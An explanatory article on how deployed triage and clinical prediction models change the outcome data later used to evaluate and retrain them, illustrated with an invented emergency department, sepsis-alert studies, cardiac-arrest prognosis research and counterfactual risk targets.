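# Retraining and evaluating a triage model that has changed its own data

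## How a triage model changes the data it learns from

Triage is sorting patients by urgency when a service cannot see everyone at once. A triage model is software that scores people so that staff see, test or treat those with higher scores sooner. Emergency nurses also sort patients without a model, using written scales. According to *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*, a 2013 paper on medical prediction, hospitals throughout Europe use one such scale, the Manchester Triage System, and medical experts chose its signs and weights without statistical modelling of patient data. A trained model gets its weights from records instead. Developers collect records of what staff knew when each patient arrived and what happened to the patient afterwards, then fit a formula that links the two.

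Unlike a written triage scale, a trained model depends on patient outcomes. Once a hospital uses the model, its scores help decide who gets quick care, which changes those patients' outcomes. Developers then use the records of those outcomes to evaluate the model and build its successor.

### Triage models in use

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which an American health system introduced in three emergency departments between 2021 and 2023. The software uses a patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or go to intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the emergency team's care, and that they will be admitted. If either of the first two probabilities passes a set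 threshold, the software recommends one of the two most urgent of five triage levels. Otherwise it recommends one of the three lower levels, based on the probability of admission. The recommendation appears on the triage nurse's screen within seconds, with a plain-language explanation, and the nurse may overrule it.

After the hospitals introduced the tool, the share of visits that nurses placed in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in the middle level fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool. These figures compare the 180 days before with the 180 days after, so other changes at the hospitals may account for part of them. The lead author also works for the diagnostics company Danaher. Even if the tool's effect was much smaller than the figures suggest, it still changed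 the route many patients took through the hospital.

England's National Health Service is extending AI triage to a far larger public. A tool in the NHS App asks patients questions, adapts them to the answers, and either directs the patient to a service (a family doctor, a pharmacy, the emergency department, advice on self-care) or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. NHS England plans to extend the tool to more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and to every user of the app by April 2028, according to its July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*. The plan follows a trial at a practice in Sussex, where 29% fewer people queued on the telephone. The announcement doesn't explain how developers train or update the tool, so it is unclear whether the app's own effects will enter the data behind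 a later version. They could easily do so, because a patient whom the app sends to a pharmacy leaves a different record from the one a doctor's appointment would have produced.

Some tools sort patients by a single test. NHS England's *Analogue to Digital* gives the example of Doncaster's hospitals, which use software for head CT scans to help triage people in the emergency department.

### Labels, scores and retraining

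A label is a recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict or use to score its predictions. Some labels capture the thing of interest more closely than others. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations from 2024, gives examples: a raised level of the protein troponin indicates a heart attack, an expert's reading of a scan records what the expert sees, and the cost of someone's care sometimes stands in for their need for it. The labels in the American tool include death as well as intensive care, surgery and admission, which are decisions made by staff who may already know the patient's triage level.

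Two measures of a model's quality are in common use, and they can disagree. The first is the AUC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) pooled four studies of critical illness or deterioration among adults in emergency departments and found an AUC of 0.874, so these models ordered roughly 87 of every 100 such pairs correctly. The reviewers add that such an AUC does not establish that patients do any better.

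Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the patients it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. The AUC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, but in a department that converts probabilities into urgency levels by threshold, it would move some very sick people into a slower queue. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, complain that calibration gets little attention when prediction models are assessed, although poor calibration can mislead clinicians and harm patients. Seven years later, Ashour and colleagues still found weak reporting of calibration among triage models.

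Even a good model becomes outdated because of drift, which is change over time in patients, care or disease that does not come from the model. Drift can be slow, as in the ageing of a population, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives as an example of change from outside. It can also be fast. The first wave of COVID-19 altered the pattern of automatic alerts for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) so much that one hospital switched its alerts off for a time, according to I.M. Matters (2023), a publication for specialists in internal medicine. Drift is the ordinary reason for retraining, which means fitting the model again to newer records. BioMed Central's *Dynamic prediction models* argues that a patient told they have a 10% chance of a heart attack in the coming year would want that figure to rest on recent data rather than data from the distant past.

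Once a triage model is in use, newer records differ from older ones partly because of the model and partly because of changes in the world. Retraining on the newer records would be uncontroversial if changes in the world were the only cause.

### An invented emergency department

An imaginary hospital's emergency department has 10,000 patients, of whom 2,000 arrive with a certain warning sign that a nurse can check at the door. At first the department has no model and sees patients in order of arrival. Of the 2,000 with the sign, 600 (30%) deteriorate, meaning that they become seriously worse after arrival. Of the 8,000 without it, 400 (5%) deteriorate, so 1,000 patients deteriorate in total.

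Developers train a model on these records. Patients with the sign have six times the risk of those without it, so the model scores all of them above everyone else. The department then opens 2,000 fast-track places, which move patients to the front of the queue, and gives them all to the patients with the sign. (In this invented department, "fast track" means priority for urgent cases, although in many real departments, including the ones Levin and colleagues studied, it means a quick stream for minor ones.) A fast-track place divides a patient's risk by six, so the risk for people with the sign falls from 30% to 5%. Everyone else now waits longer, which raises their risk by a fifth, from 5% to 6%.

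| | Patients | Deteriorate with no model | Deteriorate with the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the warning sign | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 100 (5%) |
| Without the warning sign | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 480 (6%) |
| All patients | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 580 (5.8%) |

The model is a success. Among patients with the sign, 500 fewer deteriorate, and among those without it, 80 more do, so 420 fewer patients deteriorate overall.

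The sign is still as dangerous as it was before the model. If the department closed the fast track and went back to order of arrival, 600 of those 2,000 people would deteriorate, as before. But the sign would look harmless, or even slightly protective, to an analyst who had only the records from the period with the model, because 5% of the patients with the sign deteriorated in that period, compared with 6% of the patients without it.

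The analyst couldn't discover the mistake from the two percentages alone, because drift could have produced them too. For example, ambulance crews may have begun treating the underlying condition on the way in, so that the sign no longer means much. In that case the old model is out of date and the hospital should retrain it. But if the fast track produced the figures, retraining would take priority away from the people whom priority protects. The old model's AUC on the new records would be equally poor in both cases. To tell them apart, the analyst needs to know who got a fast-track place and what it does for a patient, which a table of signs and outcomes doesn't show.

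The invented department is simpler than a real one. No nurse overrules the model, the model relies on a single sign, every deterioration is recorded, and a fast-track place has a very large effect. With many predictors and a weaker treatment, a dangerous sign would seldom appear harmless after one round. Its recorded risk might fall from 30% to 20%. That is arguably the more awkward case, because people would question a sign that looked protective but mistake a weakened one for ordinary drift.

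### Where the ideas come from

Triage models are usually prognostic models, which predict what will happen to a patient. In *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue that the more a prognostic model and the care it sets in motion improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade, because better outcomes disrupt the association between the predictors and the outcome. In the invented department, the model is still as good at finding people who would come to harm in an ordinary queue, but it appears worse because fewer of them now come to harm. Lenert and colleagues doubt that refitting is always the best answer. They recommend that developers include the treatment in the model and that hospitals closely monitor how the model performs once clinicians rely on it.

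A later simulation of intensive care, which I.M. Matters also covered, had similar results. The researchers simulated models that predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission, and found that a model in use may impair both its own performance and that of other models. The effect on other models matters to any hospital that runs several at once, because a sepsis alert can spoil the records that a triage model depends on. A simulation can establish that this mechanism works under the researchers' assumptions, but not how often it does damage in real hospitals.

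Three bodies of work offer tools for this problem. The most general covers performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. Social scientists and economists had long studied such effects when *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) formalized them mathematically for machine learning. Its opening example is a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges them likely to default, which makes default more likely.

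In their notation θ stands for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of people's features and outcomes that results when decisions follow that model. The invented department has one distribution with no model, in which the rates are 30% and 5%, and another with the model, in which they are 5% and 6%. Textbook machine learning assumes a single distribution that stays put whichever model one picks. Perdomo and colleagues instead measure a model by its expected error on the data that its own use brings about, and they call this quantity its performative risk:

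PR(θ) = the average of the loss ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong prediction. The model appears twice in the formula, as the thing being tested and as a cause of the test data. The framework deliberately excludes drift by requiring the same model to produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed. In real hospitals, drift and changes caused by the model occur together.

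The bank's prediction helps make itself true. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar case in medicine, in which a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. They contrast it with a forecast of readmission that prompts follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. Triage in the invented department resembles the readmission case at both ends of the queue. Patients with high scores get care quickly, which lowers their risk, while patients with low scores wait longer, which raises theirs.

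Selective labels are outcomes known only for people whom an earlier decision caused to be tested, treated or followed up. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), whose main example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant, and judges do not release people at random. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty from work on small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer approved an applicant whom the software would have refused, but there was no loan to track when the officer refused someone whom the software would have approved. Selective labelling affects what anyone learns about people's outcomes, whereas a performative effect changes the outcomes themselves. A triage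 model can do both, since a patient whom it ranks low may go home without the test that would have revealed an illness.

Counterfactual evaluation comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions. It judges a model against what would have happened under a stated decision, whether or not anyone took that decision. D'Amour's article comments on recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who apply the idea to bail. They write Yᵢ(d) for the outcome that person i would have had under decision d. A triage patient has at least two such outcomes, one with a fast-track place and one without, and the hospital sees only one of them. For patients with the sign, the hospital doesn't see the outcome without a fast-track place, which is the one that made them urgent.

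The notation assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person. This assumption suits courts and lenders better than hospitals, because it fails when patients wait in a queue. In the invented department, a patient without the warning sign faces a risk of 6% instead of 5% because other people have gone ahead.

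## Tracing how each recorded outcome came about

To find out why patients with the warning sign now deteriorate at a rate of only 5%, an analyst can start by drawing the steps between the model's score and the hospital's record. A triage model usually has five:

score → priority → care → outcome → record

In the invented department, a patient with a high score gets a fast-track place and is treated sooner, which lowers her risk, and someone records whether she deteriorated. Any of these influences can be missing in practice. If a nurse ignores the score, the model has no effect on that patient's care. If a fast-track patient gets a bed but sees the doctor no sooner, her higher priority has not changed her care.

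The diagram needs two additions. The first is the patient's illness, which affects the score, the outcome and whatever the nurse notices at the door, so sick patients would fare worse than healthy ones even if the model had no effect. The second is an arrow between patients, because giving one patient priority lengthens another's wait. Fybish and Susnjak describe a further effect at the start of the path, where a triage system changes which patients arrive.

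### Effects on the outcome and on the record

A masked outcome is a deterioration that priority prevented. The invented department has 500 of them, all among patients with the sign. A caused outcome is a deterioration that happened because the patient had to wait or went without care. The department has 80 of these, all among patients without the sign.

Scores can cause an outcome in two ways. A patient's own low score may lead staff to postpone or refuse treatment, or other people's high scores may push the patient down the queue. All 80 caused outcomes in the invented department arose in the second way, because the fast track shifted some harm onto the patients it overtook. The hospital cannot identify those 80 patients. Its list of 480 patients without the sign who deteriorated includes 400 who would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell from a patient's notes which group that patient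 belongs to.

A model can also change what gets recorded without changing the patient's health. Suppose nurses check blood pressure every hour on the fast track and every four hours in the waiting room. They may miss a brief fall in pressure in the waiting room that they would catch on the fast track. The closer monitoring makes high-scoring patients look sicker, which counteracts masking and makes the model look more accurate.

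Sepsis alerts are especially prone to this problem because the usual definitions of sepsis include doctors' actions. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial alert, during live use at four American health systems. Across 227,091 hospital visits, they counted a patient as having sepsis if organ function worsened around the time that staff ordered a body fluid culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics therefore helps produce the label that makes its own prediction count as correct.

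The researchers accept that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but give two reasons to worry less. Sepsis was recorded about as often after the new version arrived as before, and the hospitals had only replaced one alert with another. Neither reason is conclusive. The old alert was running at all four health systems before the switch, so it may already have affected the earlier rate. The total could also have stayed steady while sepsis was recorded more often among patients who triggered an alert and less often among those who didn't.

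The recorded sepsis rate depends on the definition used, even when nobody sees the model's scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the same commercial model at nine hospitals and hid its output from clinicians. Of the same 198,494 visits, 2.9% involved sepsis by the definition common in research, 2.0% by the one designed for public health surveillance, and 1.2% by one based on the American rules for hospital quality reporting. If a hospital changed its definition between two versions of a model, its recorded sepsis rate could fall by more than half with no change in its patients.

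### Two intensive care examples

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses two hypothetical cases to show how a model in use can mislead the people who evaluate it. In the first, a model warns of septic shock by estimating the chance that a ward patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a high score with rapid fluids and the steroid hydrocortisone, which prevent the low blood pressure. Analysts later find fewer cases among high-risk patients than the model predicted, so it appears to overestimate the risk. The prevented cases are masked outcomes, like the 500 in the invented department.

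The second model helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. ECMO requires many staff and a lot of equipment and has serious complications, so the hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Developers train the model on records from 2015 to 2020, and it predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025 the hospital therefore withholds ECMO from such patients, and they die. The developers retrain the model on those years, and it predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital would not find out, because none of its transplant patients receive it.

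If the first prediction was right, about 91 of every 100 of these transplant patients would have died under the earlier practice too, and the other nine deaths are caused outcomes. In the records, all 100 are deaths of people who were predicted to die. An auditor who compared the predicted survival of 9% with the observed survival of zero might even conclude that the model had slightly overestimated survival. A hospital that judged both models by how well their predictions matched events would be inclined to drop the one that helped patients and keep the one that harmed them.

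Balcarcel and colleagues do not estimate how often either pattern occurs. The fall to exactly 0% also requires the hospital to apply its rule without exception. If doctors overruled the model for a few transplant patients and some of them lived, the retraining data would include survivors.

### Human triage leaves the same trace

Masking appeared in real hospital records well before triage models were common. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. A program that learned simple rules from the data found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

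Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. Using a model to send them home because of this pattern would have taken away the care that lowered their death rate.

Doctors had done this sorting without a model, so a hospital's records may contain masked outcomes even before it uses its first triage model. The invented department avoids this problem only because it used to see everyone in order of arrival. In a real department, nurses have long put some patients first, and a model trained on their records learns from outcomes that those decisions affected.

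The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each predictor a visible weight. But the team chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see the weight and correct it. They could have repaired the neural networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks had learned other such patterns that nobody could see.

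Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate but still readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Asthma again appeared protective, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with lung disease or past chest pain, like those with asthma, got earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not yet investigated. The model also gave a lower risk to patients who had not been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. In that case, the doctors' judgment affected a predictor instead of the outcome.

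### When a treatment decision settles the outcome

Coma after cardiac arrest is a harder case. When doctors believe a patient will never wake, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies even if the doctors were wrong.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, examined 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome: brain death, or discharge while still unresponsive. The remaining 1,431 died, and whether they could have recovered is unknown. Staff had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected the brain to recover poorly. The other 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, and the researchers included them in this group because unrecorded decisions to withhold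 treatment may have contributed. The share of all patients with the potential to recover is therefore between 26%, if all 1,431 would have died anyway, and 86%, if all of them could have recovered.

To narrow that range, the researchers recruited 38 international experts. Groups of three or four met by video, went through a patient's history, brain scans and brain-wave recordings, and asked questions. Each expert then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. The scale had seven steps, from no chance to more likely than not. The experts spent 1,032 hours in total and made 4,381 estimates.

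| Experts' view of the chance of recovery | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All below 1% | 518 | 36.2% |
| Divided | 686 | 47.9% |
| All 1% or more | 227 | 15.9% |

In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, but in 85.8% of cases every expert put it below 10%.

The experts' typical answer did not change when they saw 34 of the cases again at least a year later. The researchers also included 30 patients who had in fact recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert rated any of them below the "good chance" step, which begins at 25%. But this checks only whether experts recognise patients who do well with treatment, and nobody can check their estimates for the patients who died. The experts knew that those patients had died, and they had gained their experience in a field where withdrawing life support hides mistaken forecasts. Experts who worked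 at the treating hospital also gave lower estimates than outsiders did.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) then used these judgments to test prediction models. Its sample from the same centre had 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 without. Each patient in the second group had three to five expert ratings, which the researchers converted to probabilities and averaged. They measured each model's accuracy on the known outcomes and how far its predictions were from the experts' averages for the unknown ones.

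A neural network trained only on patients with known outcomes had an AUC of 0.882 on those patients. For patients with unknown outcomes, its predictions differed from the experts' figures by an average of 41 percentage points. One likely reason is that 68% of the patients with known outcomes had recovered, so the network had learned from a group with unusually good outcomes. When the researchers trained a network to agree closely with the experts, the gap fell to five points and the AUC was almost unchanged at 0.884.

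The second network's probabilities were nevertheless far worse for patients with known outcomes. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose from 0.116 to 0.407. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25. The network had come close to the experts partly by lowering nearly everyone's predicted probability towards zero.

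Agreement with the experts is a weak test of a model because most of the experts' estimates were near zero. A model that gives every patient a low chance of recovery does well on this measure even if it cannot pick out the patients who the experts thought had a chance. Shen and colleagues tried three other types of model, and in each, a crude method that labelled every unknown case as a patient who could not have recovered came closer to the experts' averages than training on those averages did. The researchers warn that the experts' estimates may be wrong and that results from one centre may reflect local practice.

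The choice of label can change the prediction for an individual patient. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) compared ten ways of handling deaths that leave it unknown whether the patient would have recovered. These included leaving the deaths out, counting them all as failures to recover, and using expert opinion in various forms. The resulting models performed similarly on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%.

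### A correct prediction or harm from delay

Emergency triage rarely determines an outcome so completely, since many people who wait get better and others go home without the test that would have given them a label. Individual deaths can still be ambiguous. Suppose the invented department's fast track is full one morning when a man with the warning sign arrives. He gets a high score at 10:02, waits, collapses at 12:30 and dies. The score was a correct prediction, and the delay may also have caused his death. Both can be true because the score estimated what would happen to him in an ordinary queue, and he stayed in one.

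Time stamps can rule out some explanations. If he had collapsed at 10:03, a free fast-track place would have made no difference. If doctors had treated him fully at 10:10 and he had died anyway, the wait would be an unlikely cause. With a collapse at 12:30 and no earlier treatment, delay remains a possible cause, but the times alone cannot show that prompt treatment would have saved him. To find out whether it would have, the analyst has to compare him with similar patients who did not wait.

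The order of events also determines whether a score was a prediction. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments that used the first version of the Epic alert. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and the patient had sepsis in 2,253 of them. The median warning time was 0 minutes, so at least half of these 2,253 warnings came no earlier than the sepsis itself. Without recorded times, all of them would look like successful warnings.

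A warning can also come before the recorded onset of sepsis but after a doctor has begun to suspect it. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier test of the first version by Kamran and colleagues, in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers excluded scores produced after treatment began. Dutta and colleagues ran a similar test on the second version. By the research definition of sepsis, its AUC stayed high when they kept only the scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore have come from doctors' existing suspicions. More encouragingly, Wong and colleagues found that when the second version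 correctly flagged sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system.

Some patients leave without being seen. Odorizzi, Blais-Amyot and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Associated with Patients Leaving Without Being Seen*, counted 15,473 such departures in 170,536 emergency visits (9.1%) at one Ottawa hospital. Mataloni, Colais and colleagues (2018), in *Patients who leave Emergency Department without being seen or during treatment*, report that these patients tend to have lower triage urgency and longer waits, and are more likely to return than patients whom doctors discharge. Researchers disagree about whether these patients are also more likely to die or need admission.

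A triage model gives low priority to this sort of patient. If 9.1% of the 8,000 people without the warning sign (728 people) left the invented department, about 44 of them would deteriorate elsewhere, at a risk of 6%. If the hospital never heard of those cases, it would record 436 deteriorations in this group instead of 480, and the apparent harm from the fast track would shrink from 80 extra cases to 36.

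### What to log at deployment

Hospitals need to start recording the details needed to trace outcomes on the day a model goes live, because staff can seldom reconstruct them later. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, the current guideline for publishing prediction models, does not require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance. They recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians nearly always follow it and the model then seems to overestimate risk, the treatment may be working. Prevention is a poor explanation for predicted cases that did not occur if clinicians mostly ignore the advice.

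The log should record the model's version because the same score can mean different things. The hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied had each tuned the new alert to their own patients, and the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. The old version was also still producing scores in the background that staff did not see. An analyst who found only "sepsis score 30" in the log could not tell which model had produced it or whether it could have affected anyone's care.

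| What to log | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Score, with the time | To check that the prediction came before the outcome and before staff acted on their own suspicions |
| Model version, including local settings | To avoid mixing scores that have different meanings |
| Whether staff saw the score, and when | To tell whether the score could have influenced care |
| Priority given | To find out who gained a place and whom they overtook |
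| Reasons for overriding the model | To learn what staff noticed that the model lacked, such as a patient who looked much sicker than the numbers suggested |
| Waiting time, including the time of leaving for patients whom no doctor saw | To look for harm from delay and for outcomes that the hospital may have missed |
| Treatments and tests, each with its time | To identify outcomes that care may have prevented, and those that staff recorded only because they looked more closely |

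## Deciding which risk the model should predict

Even a complete log cannot show how the man who collapsed at 12:30 would have done on the fast track. Statisticians describe this gap with potential outcomes, the outcomes the same person would have under each available choice. For a triage patient, Y(wait) is 1 if the patient would deteriorate after waiting in the ordinary queue and 0 if not. Y(fast) is 1 if the patient would deteriorate after getting a fast-track place and 0 if not. The hospital never sees both outcomes for the same patient. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) uses the usual name for this limit, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

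Developers therefore work with probabilities for groups of similar patients. A counterfactual risk is the probability of an outcome under a stated course of care, whether or not the patient received it. A triage department has several courses of care to choose from, so the word "risk" on a nurse's screen means little until someone has stated which one it refers to.

### Four answers for one patient

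| What the model predicts | Decision it serves | With the sign | Without the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under care as it now runs, model included | How many beds and staff to plan for | 5% | 6% |
| Risk if no model were in use | Whether to use a model at all | 30% | 5% |
| Risk if this patient waits while the model runs for others | Whether this patient can safely wait | 36% | 6% |
| Benefit of being seen early | Who should get the next fast-track place | 31 points | 5.2 points |

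The first two rows give the invented department's rates with and without its model. If one patient with the warning sign lost her fast-track place while the model went on sorting everyone else, other patients would overtake her, which raises her 30% risk by a fifth to 36%. Her benefit from being seen early is the difference between her two potential risks:

P(Y(wait) = 1) − P(Y(fast) = 1) = 36% − 5% = 31 percentage points

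A patient without the sign has a 6% risk if he waits and about 0.8% on the fast track, so the fast track would lower his risk by 5.2 percentage points.

A model that perfectly predicted risk under current care would put the patients without the sign first, because their risk is 6%, compared with 5% for patients with it. Risk under current care is still the usual target because hospital records contain the outcomes of that care. For example, *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* uses the records of adults who went from the emergency department into observation or hospital care to predict critical outcomes, which came after whatever treatment each patient received. In the invented department, risk under current care and risk without a model were the same until the model went live, so developers had no reason to distinguish them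 before then.

Such differences can be large for real patients. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) studied 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, they estimated a 43% risk of death within ten years if transplants remained as available as in recent years, and 59% to 62% if nobody received one. The estimated chance of dying before receiving a transplant was 34%. The predictions used only age and type of dialysis, so they are illustrations rather than advice for patients, but each is a reasonable answer to the question "what is my risk?" The researchers also cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis, in which five of the 16 papers did not mention how the developers had handled transplants, so readers cannot tell what the predicted risk means.

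Because one triage patient's priority changes another's wait, the model's benefit doesn't equal the sum of the benefits to individual patients. Multiplying 31 points by the 2,000 patients with the sign gives 620 prevented deteriorations, but the department has only 420 fewer than before. Of the difference of 200, 120 arise because nobody would overtake these patients if all 2,000 waited, so their risk would be 30% instead of 36%. The other 80 are extra deteriorations among patients without the sign.

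*Optimal regimes with limited resources* (Sarvet, Laurendeau and Stensrud, 2024) argues that standard methods for choosing whom to treat are badly posed when resources are scarce, because they base each decision on one patient's characteristics alone. Under New York's guidelines for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic, for example, a patient's chance of getting one depends on how sick everyone else is. The paper instead defines outcomes for a whole group of patients under a rule for ranking them. In the invented department, that means comparing 580 deteriorations with 1,000.

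### When high risk does not mean high benefit

Emergency medicine usually ranks patients by risk and expects those at highest risk to benefit most. *Composite outcomes in clinical prediction modeling* (Dash, Goodacre and Sutton, 2022) describes clinical prediction as steering higher-risk patients towards interventions that do most good for those at greatest risk. This holds in the invented department, where a fast-track place divides everyone's risk by six, so the patients at highest risk get the largest reduction in percentage points.

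This may not be true elsewhere. Suppose another hospital has 100 fast-track places and 200 patients, of whom 100 have advanced heart failure and 100 have a serious infection that responds well to prompt antibiotics.

| | Deteriorate if they wait | Deteriorate if fast-tracked | Prevented by the 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Infection | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Ranking by risk gives every place to the heart failure patients, and 55 people deteriorate (35 + 20). Ranking by benefit gives every place to the patients with infections, and 44 deteriorate (40 + 4). Balcarcel and colleagues make a similar point about ECMO, which may be futile for a patient at high risk of death who has end-stage heart failure and cannot have a transplant, but may greatly help another high-risk patient.

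Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared ranking people by benefit with ranking them by risk, using data from five randomised trials: grants to poor families in India, job training, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller school classes. In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. When the researchers let their model see part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate very accurate estimates of benefit, ranking by benefit did much better than ranking by risk, even when the estimates were biased or helping the worst-off was given extra weight. Without those outcomes, most of the trials had too little information about each person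 to estimate individual benefit well. None of the five concerned emergency care, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

*When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría, 2022) offers an explanation of when risk is a good enough guide to who should be treated first. In its model, each person starts at some distance from a line between a good and a bad outcome, chance may push them across it, and treatment moves everyone the same distance. Treatment therefore helps people near the line most and does little for those who are almost certain to end up on one side. In the paper's running example, the benefit is greatest for people whose chance of a good outcome without treatment is about 44%, which in triage terms is a 56% risk of deterioration. Most emergency patients have a risk well below that, and in their range a higher risk goes with a larger benefit,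 provided that early care moves everyone a similar distance. The heart failure and infection patients do not meet that condition.

The same paper simulates how much experimental data each approach needs. When treatment affected everyone equally, an experiment with 150 treated people was enough to achieve 99% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, because the researchers could keep the existing risk scores and estimate a single number, the strength of the treatment. Estimating the benefit separately for each of 50 subgroups required about 650,000 treated people to do as well. When people at the same risk responded differently, the single-number method achieved only 50% of the possible improvement with 150 treated people, and the subgroup estimates overtook it at about 1,600 treated people.

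A department that has never run a trial of its fast track should therefore probably rank patients by the risk of waiting, with exceptions for conditions where doctors know that early treatment changes little. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) gives a similar reason for preferring risk in some preventive care: benefit tends to rise with risk, and hospitals may have far more data for estimating risk. But it has to be the risk of waiting, because ranking by risk under current care would put the invented department's patients in the wrong order.

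### Estimating the risk of waiting from records

Prediction under intervention means predicting what a patient's outcome would be under each treatment option. The ideal data come from randomised trials. With ordinary records, the analyst has to make assumptions that triage makes harder to justify. Van Geloven and colleagues set out three in their 2020 paper: exchangeability, positivity and consistency.

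Exchangeability means that the records include every important reason for giving some patients priority that also affects how patients fare. Triage nurses notice things they seldom write down, such as grey skin or a confused answer. Suppose nurses in the invented department overruled the model and let 200 patients with the sign wait because they looked well. If 30 of them deteriorated, the recorded risk of waiting would be 15%. An analyst who applied that figure to everyone with the sign would report less than half of the true risk, which is 36%.

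The error can also make treatment look harmful. In *The risks of risk assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) entered a woman's details into a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease. Her predicted five-year risk was 11% with blood pressure medication and 8% without it. The most likely reason is that doctors had prescribed the drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include. Training only on untreated people would not have helped, because the 8% figure already came from them.

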